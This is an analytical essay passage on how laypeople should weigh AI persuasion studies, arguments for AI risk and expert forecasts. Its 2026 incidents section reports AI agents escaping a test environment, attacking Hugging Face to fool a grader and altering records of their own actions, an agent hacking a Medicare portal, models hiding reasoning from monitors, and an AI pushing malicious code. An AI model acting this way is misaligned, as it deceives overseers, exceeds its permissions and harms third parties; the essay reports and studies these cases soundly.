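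People can be influenced without having a conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. Someone who refuses to discuss politics with a chatbot might still be influenced by its suggestions for finishing a sentence.

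Small effects can matter when many people use the same product. One percentage point among ten million users would be 100,000 people. However, the covert effect was small enough that the true effect could be zero.

### Getting people to listen

Outside experiments, most people who receive a message from a political chatbot ignore it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already agreed to pay attention to a long exchange full of information. He cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which AI chatbots sent text messages to voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

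On these figures, even a large laboratory effect would be very small when averaged over all the voters contacted. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift would have been about 0.2 points. If only those who stayed engaged had moved that far, it would have been less than 0.05 points.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in the laboratory does not carry over to the real world. Some of his evidence is weaker than the reply rate. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversations, because an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, and polls can miss by four points for many other reasons. He also notes that none of the five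 foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience, but that report dates from 2024, before the models that beat the champion debaters.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. But he also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. If it is right, the difficulty of getting people to listen removes much, but not all, of AI's advantage.

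People may also find it easier to avoid starting a persuasive conversation than to leave one halfway. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full payment, but they stayed for seven on average.

Some people can't do their work if they refuse to listen. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an AI model that went beyond its instructions while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. It tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers have to read proposals from strangers, because that is how such software improves. Judges, doctors and officials who handle applications are in much the same position.

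### What people miss by not listening

Refusing to listen keeps out corrections along with false arguments. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory and then corrected its case in a second conversation, after which people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Someone who refused to talk further after the first conversation would have kept the false belief. The policy works best for people who adopt it before anyone has misled them, and hardly anyone can be sure they haven't already been misled.

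Whether listening does more good than harm depends on who is talking. In that experiment, the AI raised belief in theories that were nearly always false by 13.6 points when it argued for them, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. If *f* is the share of persuaders who argue for the false side, the average change in false belief from one conversation is:

13.6*f* − 12.1(1 − *f*)

This is below zero when *f* is less than 47%, which means that listening helps on average. With the results for the AI that had to be accurate, listening helps when *f* is less than about 71%. People therefore have much more reason to avoid persuaders who can invent evidence than those who have to be accurate. The calculation treats every point of belief as equally important, which would be wrong if one of the theories might lead someone to refuse a vaccine.

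People don't refuse all persuaders equally. Someone who thinks vaccines cause autism will find it easier to avoid a doctor than a friend who agrees with them. They would then hear only persuaders from the false side, so *f* would be 100%. That would leave them worse off than if they had listened to everyone or to no one. A person who wants protection from skilled arguers has to be as willing to walk away from the ones they like as from the ones they dislike. Fantl's concern about misleading the other person, at least, doesn't rule out listening to a chatbot, since nobody's feelings depend on whether the listener has an open mind.

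It may be safer to listen but put off acting. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

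Delay does little to protect people from a persuader who needs only one quick decision, unless they insist on waiting before they decide. The charity kept the money people gave that day, even though the effect on their generosity later faded. The effect of good arguments presumably fades too, so a person who only waits will lose some true beliefs along with the false ones. They would do better to spend the time looking for the best reply to the argument, which is hard while an AI is adding six new claims with every message.

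## Refusing to update on arguments for AI risk

Anyone who looks for the best reply to an argument about the dangers of AI will find dozens of replies, and dozens of answers to those. Most readers can't tell who is right, just as Alexander couldn't tell whether Velikovsky or his critics were right. They might therefore refuse to change their minds about AI risk, as he does about ancient history.

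The argument goes roughly like this. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost everything. Developers train such a system by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals by hand, and it may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so a capable enough system could have reason to gain power and resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.

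Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about clever arguers, makes a very strong version of the argument for AI risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks people have mistaken a vague argument with many hidden assumptions for a proof. But he accepts a moderate version, in which AI systems develop many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it persistent and destructive, and the danger grows with their abilities. A layperson can set aside the strong version and still take the moderate one seriously, because showing that a disaster is nearly certain takes much more evidence than showing that it could happen.

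### Failed prophecies

Briggs (2022) posted *The AI messiah* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. The post compares the argument for AI risk to a stranger's announcement that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare well and will all die if they don't. Briggs gives such arguments almost no weight because people have made many claims of this form and all of them so far have been wrong. An article from the Social Science Research Council makes a similar comparison, describing both religious and secular prophecies in which a crisis leads to a perfect final state, whether a heavenly kingdom or a world of technological plenty.

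If 100 prophecies of this kind have failed and none has come true, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. The figure depends heavily on which predictions count. A commenter on Briggs's post suggested including a physicist's warning about atomic weapons in 1942, a doctor's warning about a new disease in January 2020, and an Aztec scout's report of strangers on the coast in 1519. Adding five such successes to the 100 failures raises the chance to 6 in 107, or nearly 6%. But the commenter picked cases that came true, and nobody has counted the false alarms about invasions and epidemics.

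The perfect record of failure among predictions of human extinction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record one that came true. A record of failure still counts against prophecies of smaller catastrophes, which would have left witnesses.

Briggs described the comparison as a natural place to start, and wasn't trying to talk anyone out of worrying about AI. A starting point is useful because people can only keep a prior if they have one. Most of Niemitz's readers already believed Charlemagne existed, but few people have a considered probability for a disaster caused by machines that don't exist yet. Someone who claims to be keeping their prior may only have a feeling that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

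### Long chains and loose concepts

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) is skeptical partly out of distrust for long chains of reasoning. If an argument has six independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the whole chain has a 26% chance of being right. If each step is 60% likely, the chance is under 5%.

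Defenders of the argument reply that disaster could happen in many ways, so blocking one isn't enough. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of disaster. A layperson who found the first picture convincing one day and the second the next could go from under 5% to over 40% without learning any new facts about AI. Soares argues that splitting the question into steps, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did, produces estimates that are too low. Sempere felt social pressure to accept Soares's argument outright, and would rather give some weight to both views.

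Sempere also worries that the concepts are too imprecise to support so much reasoning. His example is a tax on the value of land. Supporters reason that the tax won't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can respond to it by producing less land. This looks sound, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and that measurement may introduce distortion.

Many early arguments about AI imagined a machine that pursues one goal with complete consistency. Amodei calls this one of their hidden assumptions, and says his company's researchers have found that language models are messier, picking up a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. If "goal" is a poor description of what drives these systems, several steps of the argument may fail together, and multiplying separate probabilities for each step won't account for that.

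People may also hear a lopsided set of arguments. According to Sempere, a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for AI risk, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. People who think the idea is nonsense usually move on to something else, like the doubters who drop out in Trammell's account. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compares the situation to that of Christian apologists, who have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. The forecaster adds that defenders of evolution once had similar collections of answers to creationists. Having an answer to every objection is therefore only weak evidence that a position is right or wrong.

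A commenter replied to Sempere that few important considerations are left to find because people have argued about AI risk for so long. This may be true for someone who has read a thousand arguments, but an outsider has usually heard about ten, which somebody else selected.

Despite his doubts, Sempere put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. He was objecting to estimates of 80% or more, including one from a person he met who was 96% sure of doom by 2070.

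### Theory without experience

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has experience of machines more capable than humanity, so on Hume's view nobody can work out how they would behave by reasoning alone. He also advised people making plans never to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset their reasoning. By contrast, he thought reasoning on general subjects could hardly be too subtle, provided it was correct, but a forecast about AI seems closer to a practical plan.

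Hume's view doesn't support confident optimism either, since nobody has experience of such machines being safe. People have sometimes correctly predicted things they had never seen. Joseph Fourier described what we now call the greenhouse effect in the 1820s, long before anyone had measured global warming. He could rely on physics that others had tested, so it matters whether the argument for AI risk has a tested theory behind it.

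In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask that a theory about future AI systems also predict something about present ones. They don't ask for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has no such theory, and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares instead explain each new development after it has happened.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce creatures who love ice cream, and they think the motives of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that "you do get what you train for". Evolution, they argue, can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, whereas AI training directly adjusts all the connections in the network that produces the behaviour. They think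 this is more like bringing up a child, who will predictably condemn lending money at interest if raised where everyone condemns it.

An example in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., makes this less comforting. OpenAI had in effect rewarded a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users, although the company's own written rules for its models forbid flattery, so the training produced behavior that OpenAI did not want.

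Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing system could take over or survive without people, so none would gain by trying. If the pessimists' theory predicts that current systems won't plot, the absence of plots has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence for or against the theory. Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory gains no support from observations that its rivals predict equally well.

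### Trusting a community's habits

In a comment on Briggs's post, Thomas Kwa, who had chosen a career in AI safety, defended believing the argument. Kwa thinks epistemic learned helplessness is often good, but that people who take it too far become too modest and stop trusting their own reasoning just because people with superficially similar beliefs have been wrong. Someone that modest would have to accept a one in three chance that they are asleep and a 31.1% chance that Christianity is the correct religion.

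The sleep example is persuasive because people who are awake have plenty of other evidence that they are. For AI risk, Kwa's equivalent of that evidence is a community with better habits of thinking than average, whose members practise giving accurate probabilities, think for a long time and encourage scepticism. Kwa expects that someone who thinks about a question for long enough, discusses it with colleagues and invites criticism will eventually reach the right answer, or at least decide that the question is too tricky. Kwa thinks the community is clearly better at this than most groups that have expected the end of the world.

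A community that warns about AI risk could be more reliable than most doomsday groups and still usually be wrong. If one in a thousand of those groups' predictions came true, a community ten times as reliable would be right only 1% of the time. Outsiders can see that its members invite criticism, but it is harder to see whether criticism ever changes their conclusions. Outsiders can also check members' forecasts of ordinary events. If the forecasts are good, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely should happen. A good record would show that members are careful with probabilities, but it would be weaker evidence that they understand machines nobody has built.

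Their record on AI itself is more relevant. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way. This counts against two prominent people, but not against everyone who shares their concern. The spread of opinion is a bigger problem for an outsider. Sempere put the risk at about 10%, while someone he met at an effective altruism event put it at 96%. If people with similar habits of thinking can reach such different estimates, an outsider can't work out what to believe by trusting those habits.

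Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, a centre of the community, often come to think the risk is higher. Separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more open to all sorts of beliefs, true or false. A commenter answered that social pressure outside the community is even stronger in the other direction, because a machine uprising sounds ridiculous and it helps to have friends who will discuss it seriously. If both pressures exist, a change of mind after moving is weak evidence about AI.

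Kwa was very worried that the community's thinking would get worse, and thought the chance was probably over 10%. Another commenter thought that most early believers had weighed the arguments, but that later ones would increasingly join to fit in or for money. Even if Kwa's confidence was justified in 2022, an outsider can't assume that it still is. Kwa had years of experience of how the community handles criticism, while an outsider has to rely mostly on Kwa's account.

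### What the incidents of 2026 add

Judging an event takes less skill than judging a long chain of reasoning. Before 2026, the evidence of AI misbehaviour came largely from staged tests, and a commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained that people dismissed the tests as toys. The events of summer 2026 are harder to dismiss that way.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't find out for about a week. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had found a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems. They attacked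 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) explains that the agent was working on a health research task.

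These events bear on some parts of the argument much more than others.

| Step in the argument | What the incidents add |
|---|---|
| AI systems pursue results that nobody intended | Strong support |
| Developers may fail to notice | Support, since OpenAI took about a week |
| Systems seek power as a lasting aim | Little, since the agents wanted to pass a test |
| A system could defeat a determined human response | Almost nothing |
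| Developers can't correct the problem in time | Mixed, since OpenAI improved its monitoring, but only after the attack |

Suppose someone gave the whole argument a 1% chance of being right and its first step a 50% chance. Becoming certain of the first step would raise their confidence in the whole argument to 2%. To raise it further, they would have to change their mind about the later steps too.

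Alexander would rather not hear about the Bronze Age, but he is willing to discuss AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. A reader of the Redwood Research blog agreed that the agents were plausibly seeking a high score, but added that the incident doesn't establish the remaining steps from there to taking over the world, though they are a coherent threat. The incident also fits what Barnett and colleagues expected, since they had named "reward hacking", or earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend, as a plausible risk. It therefore does little to settle their dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, but it is much stronger evidence against the view that AI systems simply do what they are told.

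The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in Barnett and colleagues' main reason for optimism, that developers can make AI safer by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. Developers can fix only the problems they notice. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from earlier in 2026, includes 25 in which an agent exceeded its task and used some deception. None of those agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. By July, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were altering records of their own actions.

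In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If no more such incidents come to light, AI systems may be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. A layperson would need to know how well companies can detect misbehaviour before being reassured by a lack of incidents.

Outsiders also see only some of the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. But lists of incidents also omit evidence on the other side, like the three heads in Yudkowsky's coin example, because nobody reports the agents that did their work without trouble. Without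 a count of those agents, a reader can tell that serious misbehaviour happens but not how often.

### Precautions at 1%

Someone who refuses to update on arguments for AI risk may still want governments to reduce that risk. Suppose a layperson sticks to a 1% chance of catastrophe, based on a hundred failed prophecies, and that the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. A $50 billion government programme of safety tests that cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would save 100,000 lives on average, at $500,000 each. US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth the money for anyone who gave the catastrophe more than a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000.

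This calculation is weakest in its estimate of the programme's effect. If the tests cut the risk by only a thousandth, they would save 1,000 lives on average, at $50 million each. They could also do harm, for instance by delaying a useful medicine, and Amodei warns that regulations often backfire. A layperson who can't judge arguments about AI probably can't judge arguments about these effects either, but can still favour precautions that make sense on several views of the future. Keeping test environments secure would help protect health portals from hacking even if no AI ever threatens humanity, and Sempere likes measures such as bunkers because they would help in many kinds of disaster.

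Critics may object that the argument for acting on AI risk is Pascal's Mugging, with lives saved in place of the stranger's promised reward. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, Stevinson (2024) argued in a debate that there is negligible evidence for an AI catastrophe, and brought up the older Pascal's wager. The wager holds that eternal damnation is so terrible that it is rational to believe in God regardless of the evidence.

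The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to the safety programme, because a 1% chance is not minuscule and the stake is limited to 100 million deaths. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1%. A mugger can always make up for the listener's doubts by promising more, whereas the programme stops being worthwhile if the probability falls below 1 in 2,000.

The Pascal's mugging objection does apply when advocates count everyone who might ever live. If there could be 10 million billion future people, a one in a trillion chance of saving them all is worth 10,000 lives on average, and almost any expense seems justified. That conclusion rests entirely on the number of future people. A critic could use the same number to argue against slowing AI down, since doing so might have a one in a trillion chance of dooming everyone if a better AI would have stopped an asteroid.

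The critic can also ask where the 1% came from. One commenter on Sempere's post suspected that people who say 5% only mean that they can't rule out a catastrophe, and wondered why hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.001%, the programme would cost 50 times what it was worth. People who keep their prior therefore need a reason for that number, such as a count of past predictions, before they use it to support or reject a precaution.

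### Clever reassurance

A layperson who can't judge arguments for AI risk can't judge arguments against it either. Barnett and colleagues write well, and many readers will find no mistake in their essay. But they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the critics being wrong. They object to Yudkowsky and Soares's use of parables and analogies, yet they rely on several of their own. One compares friendly AI systems to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office and whom nobody would suspect of plotting to poison everyone. Another compares future AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world.

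Amodei is harder to classify, because he has a company to run but also says that AI could be the most serious threat to national security in a century. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable or, more generally, thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses the word as a slur, or at least to attack people instead of their arguments. Briggs's comparison with religion is fairer, because it includes a claim about how often such predictions have failed, which readers can check and dispute.

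People who refuse only the alarming arguments will end up with a lower probability of danger than their evidence supports. Suppose someone at 1% ignores every argument for AI risk but accepts three reassuring ones. They treat each reassuring argument as three times as likely to convince them if there is no danger as if there is. Their odds fall from 1 in 99 to 1 in 2,673, or about 0.04%, and the safety programme no longer looks worth paying for. If they had ignored the reassuring arguments too, they would still be at 1% and would still support the programme.

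## Deferring to experts on AI risk

Instead of keeping a 1% prior, a layperson could follow Huemer's advice and adopt the experts' view of AI risk. But several groups could claim to be the experts. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, and safety researchers have studied how they could go wrong. Some forecasters have good records that anyone can check, and staff at AI companies have used models the public hasn't seen. These groups disagree, and each has reasons to lean toward a higher or lower estimate of the risk.

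### Researchers who build AI

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or to disempower humanity permanently and severely. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

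Other respondents, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. That figure and the 5% figure can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Answers that change this much with the wording are probably rough impressions, so they support "unlikely but far from negligible" better than they support 5%.

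The survey's critics also worry about who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded. If half of them would have said 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on what the rest thought. The real uncertainty is much smaller, since Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could compare groups only on observable traits, such as where people worked, so they couldn't tell whether others declined for Dietterich's reason.

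A larger problem for Huemer's rule is that many of these researchers may never have examined the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more power and resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they read the arguments, or they might have stopped reading because the arguments looked weak. Either way, Huemer makes an exception for experts who haven't generally tried to assess the arguments, and researchers can learn to train neural networks without considering what happens when one becomes more capable than its makers.

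Researchers also have a personal interest in believing that their life's work is harmless, though some may enjoy thinking that it is powerful enough to end the world.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could favour this even if they thought disaster was unlikely, just as most people who thought a plane had a 5% chance of crashing would want the airline to ground it.

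### Researchers who study the danger

Safety researchers have read the arguments, but many chose the subject because it already worried them. Their agreement about the risk is therefore weaker evidence than geologists' agreement that continents move, since people don't generally go into geology because they already believe that.

A survey at a public event at Harvard University shows how large such a selection effect might be. Before the event, audience members gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question similar to one on which AI researchers had averaged 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the questions were also worded differently and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

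Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks and 46% from Paul Christiano. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher outside that group, gives less than 0.01%. The listed estimates cover different outcomes, including extinction and a permanent loss of power. Christiano's 46% was the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a 20% chance that most people die in that period.

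Some estimates also depend on what people do next. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a 50% chance of disaster if AI companies press ahead as fast as they can. Two people might agree with him about that, and also agree that the chance would be 10% if companies slowed down. If one thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will press ahead and the other thinks it is 20%, their overall probabilities of disaster will be 42% and 18%, although they disagree only about what companies will do. A layperson who wants an expert's view of the technology should ask for the probability of disaster in each case.

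### Forecasters with good records

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get experts and skilled forecasters to resolve their differences in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. They worked alone at first and then in groups, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

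The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

This makes it hard to recommend that laypeople settle the matter by studying the arguments. The participants were unusually able, had money at stake and could question their opponents for months, so a layperson with only a few days is unlikely to do better. They also barely changed their minds, whereas an AI moved ordinary people by about 13 points in 15-minute political conversations. The lack of movement on both sides doesn't show whether participants who knew the subject were better at resisting bad arguments or just more attached to their views.

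The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of experts concerned about AI and a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute asked both groups which events before 2030 would change their minds most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point on average, so even people who agree on what to watch for expect to go on disagreeing.

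Track records might show whether to trust superforecasters or experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone who planned to side with the group with the better record would have no reason to prefer either.

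Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so the result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. But this is only one question, and predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

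Short-run records are also a poor test of very small probabilities. If all 38 questions had been about disasters with a true chance of 3% each, and a forecaster had given each one 0.4%, there would still be a 31% chance that none happened and the forecaster's record looked perfect. Superforecasters have earned trust on questions that resemble past ones, where staying close to past frequencies works well. This habit could mislead them about a technology with no close precedent, but it could equally keep them from being swayed by a gripping story.

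### People who have seen the newest models

Staff at AI companies have evidence that the other groups lack. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

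A journalist looking for worried employees will find some at any large company. If two companies had 8,000 staff between them and only 5% were worried, there would still be 400 people to interview. The number of sources is therefore weak evidence of how common the worry is. The sources' descriptions of what happened in tests are more useful, because those don't depend on how many colleagues share their fears.

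The employees' warnings also go against their financial interests if they own shares whose value depends on selling the models. A warning from someone with a reason to stay quiet deserves more weight, much as an unfavourable finding about a drug is more convincing when the drug's maker paid for the study. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who found that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

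But frightening claims about a product can also advertise its power. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed paperwork to sell shares to the public. Coxon denies that the fear is a marketing stunt, and his resignation is good evidence that he is sincere. It is weaker evidence that he is right about the danger, since people also leave their jobs over dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

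Outside evaluators have less to gain. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

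METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public suggests that it would have disputed that the risk was low if it had seen reason to, so its agreement is some evidence. But Anthropic had power over what METR published. It could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Readers of that assessment cannot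 check METR's reasoning even if they have the skill, so they have to defer to METR or do without its findings.

METR's reassurance and the employees' alarm may both be right, because they concern different models. METR judged the models that existed in July, while Mills's sources were describing more powerful ones in November. If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A layperson who defers to an evaluator therefore also needs to check when the evaluation was done.

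### How soon

People also draw different conclusions from the same evidence when they forecast when AI will overtake humans. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He points out that AI has solved hundreds of difficult mathematical problems, and argues that AI research involves many problems that are similarly well defined.

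Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, has seen the same results but thinks they imply less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within about three years AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of this above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep speeding up research for long without much more computing power, and progress in mathematics cannot settle whether he is right.

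Patel's change of mind is better evidence than the opinion of someone who has always expected superintelligence soon, because he had publicly defended a slower forecast and can explain what changed. But he had also spent three months debating the subject with people who know far more about it than most listeners do, so Sempere's worry about people who move to the Bay Area applies to him in a milder form. A layperson should probably move towards faster forecasts after reading Patel, and part of the way back after reading Erdil.

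### Combining the forecasts

A layperson who wants a single number from all these experts has to decide how to combine their answers. Take five invented forecasts of a catastrophe: 0.4%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.7% and their median is 5%. A third method is to turn each forecast into odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

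(0.0040 × 0.0309 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.059, or 5.6%

This is the geometric mean of the odds. The next table shows how each result changes if one of the extreme forecasters becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.7% | 5% | 5.6% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 21.7% | 5% | 8.4% |
| The 0.4% becomes 0.004% | 13.6% | 5% | 2.3% |

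A sceptic who becomes a hundred times more sceptical barely changes the mean estimate of the risk, but one very worried person can raise it a lot. This is why the mean in the 2023 survey of researchers was more than three times the median, and why one newspaper could accurately report the result as 5% (the median) and another as 16% (the mean).

The right way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of the five understands how AI will develop, and each is equally likely to be that person, the mean is correct. If they are all making rough estimates of the same risk and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is better. If we suspect that the most extreme answers come from people who are careless or making a point, the median makes sense. Since nobody knows which case describes the experts on AI, reporting a range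 is more honest than picking one method.

The choice of experts can matter even more. Replacing the people who said 5% and 10% with two more who say 0.4% would cut the median from 5% to 0.4%. Someone who counts mostly superforecasters will get a similarly low number, while someone who counts mostly safety researchers will get a far higher one. None of these methods corrects for mistakes the experts share, for example because they all relied on the same few essays.

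### Whether to suspend judgement

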